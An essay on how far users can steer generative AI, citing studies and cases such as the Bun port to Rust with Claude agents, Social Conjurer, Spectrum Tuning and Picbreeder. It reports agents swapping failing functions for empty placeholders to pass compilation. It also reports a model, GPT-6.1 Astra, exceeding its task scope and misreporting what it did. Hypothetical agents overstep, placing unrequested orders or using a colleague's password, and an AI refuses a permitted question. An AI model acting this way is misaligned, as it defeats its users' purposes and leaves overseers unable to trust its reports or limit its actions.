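Kees and Janus compare prompting a base model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The comparison works against their conclusion, because the ground has no goals, yet its slope affects where the ball ends up. A model can likewise pull text in a particular direction without anyone intending it. Janus reports, for example, that early historical simulations slid rapidly into surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror.

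A person can resist such a habit, but it takes work. If four out of five continuations turn toward horror, the novelist has to read five on average to find one that doesn't, and if 99 out of 100 do, she has to read 100. She also has to notice the habit. If nearly every continuation makes the ferryman a gruff old man with a secret, she may think that's just who he is.

Some characters in the text have goals too. When a base model continues a novelist's story about a swindler, it may write exactly the lines a swindler would use to get the money. One commenter on *Cyborgism* asked what to make of simulated characters that seem to pursue goals. Kees and Janus could fairly answer that the scheme belongs to the swindler and not to the model, but it still drives the plot even though the novelist didn't devise it.

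### Choosing from somebody else's menu

A person can make every choice and still have no say in what the options are. Singh and colleagues describe Lode Encoder, a tool for making game levels, which generates complete levels and lets the designer paint parts of them into her own. It has no ordinary editing tools, so she chooses every part of her level, but only from what the AI has generated.

Loom is less restrictive because its user can also type her own text. Suppose the keeper dies in all eight continuations and the novelist picks the funniest death. She has chosen only how he dies, because the model generated no continuation in which he lives. She could have typed a sentence that saved him, but only if she had thought of it.

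Researchers could measure who steers by having one novelist write with several models, and several novelists write with one model. If the tone changed with the novelist and the plot changed with the model, the novelist would be steering the tone much more than the plot.

The origin of Loom is a good example of mixed direction. Janus was using a game based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and already wanted an interface that could show many continuations at once and save them as a tree. In one story, a character began to explain a "Loom Space". Janus branched the story and had another character ask about it. One of the later branches contained an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", with its interface and principles of use, and Janus later built the tool.

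Janus credits the manual to the many earlier selections, which had adapted the story to what was on Janus's mind. But Janus admits to not having chosen or expected the story's premise, or even expected the answer to be a manual. Janus says a person can constrain any feature of the text, but only a limited number at once. So Janus supplied the purpose, but the model determined much of the form.

### The text also changes the person

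The argument also assumes that the person's preferences stay her own while she chooses. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe a person and an AI as parts of one feedback loop. They write the person's beliefs and intentions at step $t$ as $z^{H}_t$, and let them change according to

$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}(z^{H}_t,\ a^{AI}_t,\ a^{H}_t,\ o^{H}_t)$$

where $a^{AI}_t$ is what the AI does, $a^{H}_t$ is what the person does and $o^{H}_t$ is what she observes. Because the AI's action appears in the formula, her next choice may depend partly on the model's last output. The formula doesn't say how large the effect is. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, it was large enough to change people's views without their noticing.

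A commenter on *Cyborgism* reported something similar from long sessions with a branching tool. He wrote that the barrier between his thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing a video game controller, and warned that this left him open to being hurt by what the characters said. Janus recognised the experience and had designed interfaces to encourage it, but also found that seeing many continuations side by side weakened the effect, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. This is a point in favour of Loom over an ordinary chat window, which shows one answer at a time.

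### Post-trained models and the authors' own doubts

Kees and Janus restrict their claim to base models, but most people now use post-trained ones. They describe the ChatGPT of early 2023 as a limited character with a clear bias toward answering in a similar way each time. Newer models also have stable tendencies, such as the helpfulness that makes a six-year-old character recite the melting point of iron. Whether or not these tendencies count as goals, they push the output in a direction the user didn't choose. Post-training can also make continuations less varied, which leaves the user less to choose from. This is partly why Janus avoids post-trained models. When four continuations are nearly identical, choosing among them gives the novelist almost no bits of selection.

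The authors acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal. They also see a significant risk of building systems in which the person is not the source of agency, partly because nobody has a formal account of agency. They expect people to be constantly tempted to hand over some of the steering. A missile designer, for example, can improve the missile's shape and sights, but she gets much better accuracy by installing a computer that corrects its course. Each such step makes the tool more useful and a little more like an agent.

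One commenter thought the most fundamental objection was that we can't yet say whether a person keeps control over the cyborg she becomes part of. Another expected a failure to look less like a struggle between person and machine than like new goals that neither started with. A third, who liked the proposal, wrote that "the human is doing the steering" captures an important truth but isn't always true.

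A person using a base model in Loom may well be the only one with a purpose for the whole text, and she can reject anything that doesn't serve it. This control is valuable, but all the direction may not come from her, because a text can also get its direction from habits, the available options and changes in the person herself.

Having a person choose every branch is also slow. Several commenters brought up Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when only part of it speeds up. If a model takes over a share $p$ of the work, the whole job gets at most $1/(1-p)$ times faster, even if the model works instantly. The job can go at most twice as fast if the model does half the work, and ten times as fast if it does 90%. Anyone who wants to go faster than that has to stop choosing every branch.

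### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to port Bun, the widely used program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, without making every choice himself. Zig leaves it to programmers to release memory they have finished with, and many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that porting Bun's 535,496 lines would have taken a small team a full year. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, in which up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

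Sumner made the large decisions himself. He chose to port everything at once, keep the Rust code as close as possible to the Zig code, and leave improvements for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then analyzed the code to work out how long each piece of memory had to last. Sumner read the resulting documents, had other agents check them for contradictions, and tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

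In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught new code that compiled but released memory another part of the program was still using.

The compiler and Bun's existing tests checked the work without relying on an agent's opinion. At one stage, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. The tests contain about a million assertions and are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the new version as well as the old. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

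Several things went wrong, and Sumner usually responded by changing the workflow instead of the code:

| What happened | What he changed |
|---|---|
| Agents disrupted one another's unsaved work | He banned the commands responsible |
| Asked to get every part to compile, agents replaced failing functions with empty placeholders | He told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification |
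| Heavy tests used up the machine's resources | He had the operating system limit memory and processing power |

The placeholders followed the wording of his request but defeated its purpose. (Agents can also fail by exceeding their instructions.) After he edited the prompt, the placeholders and long excuses stopped within a few hours. The heavy tests were harder to control. He says they needed stronger isolation than a request in the prompt, and the machine still crashed several times.

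He left nearly everything else to the agents, including the wording of almost every line, many decisions about memory, and where to move code that had circular dependencies. They also did most of the reviewing. The port took 6,502 commits, or saved sets of changes, some of which contained thousands of lines. Spending one minute on each commit would have taken him 108 hours, almost ten hours a day.

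Sumner steered very differently from Janus. He set the goal and could stop the work at any time, but agents made the proposals, and agents and tests determined which were accepted. He influenced those decisions through the guide, the reviewers' instructions and the tests. He still had a good deal of control over what Bun does, but much less over how the code does it, except where he had written a rule or happened to look.

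The job suited this method unusually well because the old program defined almost everything the new one should do, the tests could check the result with little effort, and the supervisor had written the first version himself. The designer has none of these advantages with her poster.

The account also comes from an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an early version of the company's own model. Willison (2026) independently checked one of Sumner's claims, that recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already ran on the Rust port. He searched his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun version 1.4.0, while the latest version on Bun's public release page was 1.3.14. This supports Sumner's claim but doesn't show how many new bugs the port contains.

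### When several people give instructions

Sumner was the only person directing his agents, but the four friends building a virtual harbour may want different things. A system can respond well to each of them and still leave the group unhappy.

*Social Conjuring* (Kobenova, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2024) describes Social Conjurer, a system that lets several people build a shared virtual world with an AI. A user types or sketches a request, such as "create an amusement park at night". A language model decides whether the request needs new program code or only scenery and objects. Other modules then find the objects and arrange them. The result first appears in that user's copy of the world, and a networking module then sends it to everyone else.

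The system treats each request as a change to the shared world, so users must settle their disagreements by talking. Suppose one friend scores fog 10 and a clear sky 3, while another scores fog 2 and a clear sky 9. Both would score light mist 7. Mist has the highest total, 14 compared with 12 for each alternative, but neither friend has a reason to request it unless they discuss the weather first.

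Twelve people tried the system in pairs. They first built a scene together on one laptop, with a virtual-reality headset available, and then built another on separate devices. They discussed what to ask for and how to word it when they shared the laptop. Several said they talked less on separate devices, and the scenes made that way tended to be less coherent. One participant couldn't really see what her partner was creating and wanted a way to communicate outside the tool. The separate-device task also came second and used a version with different features, so working on separate devices may not be the only cause.

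For the version with separate devices, participants gave an average of 4.75 out of 7 to the statement that the tool helped them collaborate, but only 2.83 to the statement that they had achieved what they had in mind. The failures were partly due to the system, which gave one participant a football helmet when he asked for a helmet to go with a bicycle.

Social Conjurer also had a rule about authority that its designers hadn't wanted. Its networking software assigned each object to its creator, and nobody else could move it or change its behaviour. If the first friend conjures the lighthouse, the third can't drag it to the end of the pier. Kobenova and colleagues report that this caused friction when people tried to change things together. The rule protects each person's work from the others, but a group should be able to decide whether it wants that protection.

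### Ranking the developer, the operator and the user

Companies that sell language models have a similar problem, because the company, the business that builds an application and the person using it may all give the model instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the instructions of the business, which it calls the developer, and then the user's instructions. Below these are default behaviours that a developer or user can change.

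Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, calls the business the operator. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the operator, then the user, but the order isn't strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

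On the festival's website, the festival is the operator and the boy talking to Nell is the user. If the festival limits Nell to questions about the harbour and the boy asks for help with his fractions, Nell should decline, because the festival, not the boy, steers her on this point. But if the festival told Nell to trick children into giving their home addresses, she should refuse.

A ranking settles conflicts only between parties of different rank. It doesn't help two friends who disagree about fog, since both are users. It also works only if the model follows it, and the earlier experiments with system prompts showed that a model's default manner can override an operator's instructions.

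### Is a refusal a failure of steerability?

When the boy doesn't get help with his fractions, there are three possible explanations. The model may be unable to do fractions, it may be able to do them but get them wrong half the time, or it may be able to do them reliably and decline. He ends up without an answer in each case, but the remedies are different:

| | Can the model produce the answer? | What happens if he keeps asking | Who can change it |
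|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | No | He gets wrong answers | The model's developer |
| Unreliability | Yes | He gets some right answers and some wrong ones | The developer, or a user who can recognise a right answer |
| Refusal | Yes | Nell declines | Whoever set the limit |

Inability belongs to the producibility gap, and unreliability and refusal both belong to the steerability gap.

Repeating the request helps to distinguish inability from refusal, though even a long run of wrong answers doesn't prove inability. A model may also refuse inconsistently, so that a user gets an answer on the third try, which makes the limit itself unreliable.

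When Nell declines to discuss fractions, steerability fails for the boy, as it did for the fraudster who wanted a fake letter from a bank. Whether the system has failed depends on who was entitled to decide. Nell is following a decision the festival made before the boy arrived. The festival is using its power to stop the work, as an editor does when she cancels an article.

Sometimes an AI refuses a request when nobody decided it should. Suppose a child asks how the lifeboat's engine works, and Nell declines because the question sounds technical. Her refusal fails both the child and the festival, which wanted her to answer. An evaluator can't distinguish this case from the fractions case by counting refusals, and has to compare each refusal with what the operator and the developer intended.

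A refusal is also easier to deal with when the model states it openly. If Nell says she can talk only about the harbour, the boy can take his fractions to a teacher. If she gives a vague or deliberately poor answer instead, she will seem unreliable, and he may spend the afternoon rewording a question she was never going to answer.

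## Whether better steering means fewer surprises

The festival wanted Nell to explain the lifeboat's engine, so it would be surprised if she refused. It would also be surprised if she said the engine snores like her grandfather, though probably nobody there would mind. A perfectly steerable Nell might still surprise the festival, unless perfect steering meant producing exactly what the festival had in mind.

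### Unforeseen, unintended and unwanted

An output is unforeseen if it has features the user didn't predict, unintended if it has features she wasn't trying to get, and unwanted if it has features she would rather do without. These often go together, but they don't have to:

| What the designer gets | Unforeseen | Unintended | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cottage that she likes | Yes | Yes | No |
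| The eleventh poster in a row with the tower in the middle | No | Yes | Yes |
| A riddle for the leaflet, as requested, whose answer she can't guess | Yes | No | No |
| An ugly logo that she asked for because the sponsor insisted | No | No | Yes |

A surprise is an unforeseen output, whether welcome or not. Steering is meant to prevent unintended outputs, so whether it also prevents surprises is a separate question.

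### Where surprises come from

Some surprises come from random variation. The designer runs the same prompt twice, and the second picture has a gull in it.

Other surprises are details the model fills in. She asks a language model to announce the festival but forgets to give a time, and the model writes that the gates open at ten. Running the prompt again with new seeds helps show whether a detail comes from chance or from the model's tendencies. If the gates open at ten in every run, the detail comes almost entirely from the model's tendencies.

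A model can also misread a request. The designer asks for white horses on the sea, meaning waves with foaming crests, and gets actual horses galloping through the surf.

Finally, an agent can act beyond its instructions. The designer asks it to collect prices from three printers, and it places an order with the cheapest. OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of similar behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Poor disclosure makes overstepping worse, because the designer may not learn about the order until the posters arrive.

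Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that asked before every step would rarely surprise anyone, but it would save its user little work. The public evidence doesn't show how serious the problem was. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report didn't name them.

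### The argument for a trade-off

The case for expecting fewer surprises from a more steerable system is short:

1. In a steerable system, the user's intention fixes the output.
2. A surprising output has features that her intention didn't fix.
3. So the more steerable a system is, the less it surprises.

The first premise could mean that the user's intention fixes every feature of the output, or only some of them. The conclusion follows on the first reading, but hardly anyone has an intention that detailed. The second reading is plausible, but the features her intention doesn't cover can still surprise her.

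The definition of the steerability gap shows how much room is left. Let $A$ be the set of outputs that the user likes best among all those the model can produce. If the steerability gap is zero, she gets a member of $A$, but the definition doesn't determine which one. If $A$ has $N$ members and they all seem equally likely to her, then her surprise, measured in bits, is

$$\log_2 N$$

Suppose the designer of the earlier poster with twenty yes-or-no features cares about only five of them. If her request has no effect on the model's output and every combination seems equally likely, the poster carries 20 bits of surprise. If the model follows her request perfectly, $N$ is $2^{15}$ and the poster still carries 15 bits. Perfect steering therefore removes a quarter of the surprise, and it would remove all of it only if she also cared about the other fifteen features.

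Surprise also depends on how well she knows the model. After a hundred posters, she may expect a cottage next to every lighthouse and no longer be surprised by it, even though the model is no easier to steer.

Successful steering can even add surprises. A developer may train a model to do one thing and find that its behaviour has changed in other ways, as happened with emergent misalignment and the GPT-4o update. When several people share a system, as in the virtual worlds of *Social Conjuring*, a lighthouse that one person meant to create may surprise everyone else.

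### Asking for a surprise

A user can also intend to be surprised. The novelist asks for an ending she won't see coming, and the model writes that the keeper drowns in a storm, which she guessed on the first page. A more steerable model would surprise her more because it would be better at giving her what she asked for.

A defender of the argument could reply that the novelist intended only that the ending be unexpected, so her intention still didn't fix its details. This is correct, but the conclusion is still wrong, because a model that reliably delivers what she intended will reliably surprise her.

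A user who asks for a surprising ending to a story wants one that still makes sense of what came before. The model has to predict the ending she expects and write a different one that fits the story. Turning up the randomness is a poor substitute for this, because it could produce an ending that is unexpected but unrelated to the story, such as an invasion from Mars. She also wants the surprise confined to the plot, so an ending in Portuguese would annoy her.

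### Variety followed by a choice

Unforeseen drafts can help a user reach a goal that she can recognise but not describe. Suppose one in twenty of the model's posters would suit the designer. If she asks for twenty versions and they vary independently, the chance that at least one suits her is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the twenty versions are only two pictures with small differences, the chance falls to about 10%. The second model gives her fewer surprises and makes it harder to get a poster she likes.

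The poster she picks doesn't surprise her much, because she looked at it before choosing. So the argument may be right about the final output but wrong about the drafts. Even the final output can surprise her, for example if she notices only after printing that the name on a boat is misspelt.

### The restricted-seed experiment

Vafa and colleagues deliberately created a trade-off by limiting what a model could generate. They made versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo that could use only one, two or three seeds instead of the usual 4,294,967,294. As in the main experiment, people then tried to copy a picture by prompting. In the one-seed version, every attempt used the same seed as the goal picture. In the two-seed version, each attempt randomly used either that seed or one other.

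They also measured the range of pictures each version could produce. They took 50 pictures made by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and looked for the closest match each version could generate. Since they couldn't try every prompt, they had a language model write slight variations of the prompt behind each picture and tested up to 30 combinations of prompt and seed.

With versions of the model that had fewer seeds, people copied their goals more closely, so the steerability gap shrank, but those versions could not match the outside pictures as closely, so the producibility gap grew. This partly supports the argument, since removing a source of random variation made the model easier to steer.

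But the result depends on an advantage that ordinary users don't have. People given only one seed were automatically using the goal picture's seed. The designer's goal is in her head, so it has no seed for her to use, and choosing a seed didn't significantly help people who had no way of knowing the right one.

The loss of producibility may also be smaller than reported. A one-seed version makes one picture per prompt, so unless the researchers wrote 30 prompts for each target picture, it had fewer chances of a close match than the full model.

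Vafa and colleagues themselves call this trade-off artificial and say that a model can improve on both measures. Their example is OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2. People still copied pictures more closely with it, achieving an average similarity of 0.62 compared with 0.52. The experiment didn't ask participants to predict anything, so it bears on surprise only indirectly.

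### Lost variety after post-training

Post-training can cause a larger loss of variety. In the extreme case, known as mode collapse, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Gwern's *AI mode collapse* directory lists well over a hundred papers, essays and posts related to the problem, most from 2022 to 2026.

If the argument were right in general, this loss would at least make the models easier to steer, but *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training made one kind of steering harder. This kind is in-context steerability, which is how well a model uses new information in the prompt to change its output probabilities. A model needs it to write an email in the user's style after seeing a few of her emails, but not to solve a sum, where the prompt only has to draw out an ability the model already has.

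They tested this on more than 90 tasks, such as predicting one person's survey answers from her earlier ones. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Where they could score accuracy, instruction tuning significantly lowered it in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person prefers, which is close to what the tuning is for. On eight ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

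Sorensen and colleagues then tried to restore what the base models had lost. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and trains it on a description $z$ followed by several examples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the same source, in random order. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid z, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

For instance, $z$ might be "slogans by this designer", followed by ten of her slogans. The model has only the description when it predicts the first slogan, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. From the second slogan on, it does best by shifting toward her style. The same training therefore rewards variety when the prompt contains little information and adaptation when it contains more.

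These are the results for Gemma on a task that none of the versions had trained on through this method, predicting individuals' answers to a values survey. The last column converts the paper's measure of error into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's actual answer:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Correct answers | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 22% |
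| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 2% |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 26% |

The instruction-tuned version picked the right answer almost as often as the others, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. So at least on this task, post-training mainly harmed the model's ability to assign reasonable probability to other answers. Across all the held-out multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave better probabilities than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. On free-text tasks, it mostly matched the base model.

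To test variety, the researchers used 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. They took 100 answers from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. Suppose one model gives 95 valid answers but only 12 distinct ones, while another gives 70 valid answers, 60 of them distinct. The first is better for someone who will take a single answer, because that answer is more likely to be valid, but the second offers more to choose from. Sorensen and colleagues report that Spectrum Tuning often covered more of the possible answers than either the base or the instruction-tuned models.

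Ordinary post-training reduced both variety and in-context steerability, and Spectrum Tuning improved both, which is good evidence against a general trade-off between them. If a model already gives nearly all its probability to one style of slogan, it can't adjust much to the designer's examples.

It doesn't show that Spectrum Tuning would help her in practice. No people with goals of their own took part, and the method leaves out chat-style training, so the results don't show whether the models would follow a plain request as well as an assistant does. All three models are also small and date from 2024 or 2025.

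### Picbreeder

The trade-off argument assumes that aiming at an output is a good way to get it. The strongest evidence against this comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. As *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) describes it, a user picked the most promising pictures from a set, the program combined and mutated them to make the next generation, and the user picked again. Users published more than 10,000 pictures, which others could then breed further.

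Each picture came from a small mathematical network that the user never saw. Most such networks produce meaningless blobs, according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), yet people found thousands of interesting pictures. There was no site-wide goal, though users might form their own along the way.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) gives an example. Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled wheels. A few steps later he had a picture of a car. He hadn't been trying to make a car, and if he had, he would have had little reason to start with an alien's face.

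### The search that couldn't find the pictures again

In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether a search could find a published Picbreeder picture by aiming at it. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm for combining and mutating networks, but replaced the users' free choices with an automated search that had the picture as its objective.

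*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that users had reached two of the pictures, a skull in 74 generations and a butterfly in 90, but that the automated search could not rediscover either. Woolley and Stanley conclude that the algorithm did not cause the failure, because the same algorithm had produced the users' pictures.

The likely cause is deception, the term *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses for cases where rewarding progress toward a goal keeps a search from reaching it. Suppose a program scores pictures by their resemblance to the car, and its current picture is a blob that scores 0.30. The alien face scores only 0.25, even though it is a few steps away from a car. A search that accepts only improvements will reject the face and keep refining blobs. Stanley kept the face because he liked it.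 *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem is worse for more ambitious goals, because the further away a goal is, the less useful resemblance to it is for finding the way there.

This result may not apply far beyond Picbreeder, partly because the comparison is rather unfair to searching for a specific target. Picbreeder's users had to find *some* interesting picture, while the automated search had to find a particular one. If someone had asked the users for that exact skull before it existed, they would probably have failed too.

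The failure also depends on the method of search. A search that keeps only the closest matches is a bad way to aim for the skull, but other methods do better. Gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce the error, can train a network to produce an almost identical skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) notes that this works well when the network's structure is set in advance, and that the evolutionary search does better when it also collects a variety of pictures along the way.

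The experiment also doesn't show that people fail when they aim, because its automated search couldn't do what Stanley did when he saw wheels in a pair of eyes. Once he noticed them, he aimed for a car and quickly got one. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, people who copied pictures by choosing among variations had a goal from the start and also got closer to it. Their first prompt described the goal, so they had much less far to go. Together, these results suggest that aiming works well when the goal is near and that openness to surprise helps most when it is far away.

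The openness may not have to come from a person. In the 2026 work, models that process both pictures and text replaced Picbreeder's users, again without an overall goal. The researchers call the resulting pictures a step-change in quality and interestingness over earlier automated attempts, though they are judging their own system.

### A camera that doesn't take the picture you see

Surprises may help a user find a good picture, but she may not enjoy them. For *Exploring Instant Photography using Generative AI*, Yin, Chiang and Xiao (2026) built an instant camera that prints an altered version of the scene in front of it. The user points the camera, says what she wants and picks one of four styles. A language model turns her words into keywords, an image model combines these with the photograph, and about a minute later she has a print. In one case, the language model turned "I am hungry"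 into keywords that included "delicious meal" and "appetizing presentation".

Fifteen people each walked around a university with the camera for about 50 minutes and then talked about their pictures. Their reactions depended heavily on what they had expected. Those who wanted a specific image were often frustrated or disappointed. One found it jarring when the camera completely changed the background, and said the result was rarely better than what he had imagined. People with only a loose idea tended to enjoy the surprise. The participant who had said she was hungry, with no particular picture in mind, found the result "more fun and serendipitous".

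Some of them even looked forward to not knowing what would come out. They guessed while they waited for the print, and one compared the camera favourably to a Polaroid because "it's a crapshoot".

Yin and colleagues conclude that giving people more input raised their expectations, and so their frustration when the camera didn't produce what they wanted. If so, a control that only partly works can be more annoying than no control, because it leads users to expect a specific result that the system then fails to produce. But everyone used the same camera, so the study can't show what effect a more or less steerable one would have had. A researcher also accompanied the participants, which may have made them a little more positive.

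### Composers who wanted more control and liked the surprises

Bougueng Tchemeube, Ens and colleagues (2025) report something similar from music in *Evaluating Human-AI Interaction via Usability, User Experience and Acceptance Measures for MMM-C*. In the summer of 2022, 18 experienced composers, ten of them professionals, used a tool that fills in selected bars of a piece. Its only control, temperature, ran from conservative to experimental. The composers arranged one short piece, made a variation of another and composed a third, and could edit whatever the tool produced.

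Users rated how easily they could control the tool at only 5.2 out of 10, and their wish for more control at 9.5. Half of them described trouble steering it. One wrote that the lack of controls made it feel like "a more random process than a creative one". Thirteen of them completed a questionnaire on how well the tool supported creative work. Yet enjoyment scored highest there, at 3.85 out of 5, while expressiveness scored lowest, at 2.85. Many users described good musical surprises, including variations that they wouldn't have written themselves.

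These composers evidently thought they could have both surprise and control. They generated a passage again and again, kept what they liked and edited it heavily, so the surprises became material to work with. One of them complained about how hard the system was to control, then immediately wrote that "using the system experimentally without specific results in mind was enjoyable".

The study didn't test a version of the tool with more controls, so it can't show whether adding them would have made the tool less enjoyable. The participants were also volunteer testers for Steinberg, which employed three of the researchers and made the software that hosted the tool. People who volunteer to test new software for weeks probably like surprises more than most.

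### When the argument holds

The argument works when the user would accept only one output, or a few similar ones, and knows beforehand what it looks like. Two examples are a programmer who wants a bug fixed with a one-token change and someone copying a picture still on her screen. For them, any surprise in the result is an error, and better steering removes it.

The designer is in this position for part of her poster. She knows where the tower should stand, so a more steerable model will surprise her less about the tower. She has no view about the clouds, and better steering will leave them as unpredictable as before, unless she has seen some she likes and can lock them in place. What better steering does therefore depends on where a surprise comes from:

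| Source of surprise | Effect of better steering |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Removes it from features the user has specified |
| Details the model fills in | Little, until she has a view on them and can express it |
| Misread request | Removes it |
| Agent acting beyond its instructions | Removes it, if the limits of the task are part of what she can steer |

The argument fails for someone who is still working out what she wants. It also fails for someone who has asked for a surprise, because better steering then makes a surprise more likely. The essay writer who couldn't name a tone needed drafts she hadn't foreseen. For her, a more steerable system offers varied drafts, then follows her instructions once she objects to something or finds a draft she likes.

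A user may want an agent to surprise her in some ways but not others. An engineer may be delighted that an agent found a faster method than she had in mind, but appalled that it used a colleague's password to test it. To allow the first surprise and prevent the second, she must be able to leave the choice of method open while limiting what the agent may access, and the agent must stop and ask when a method would exceed those limits.
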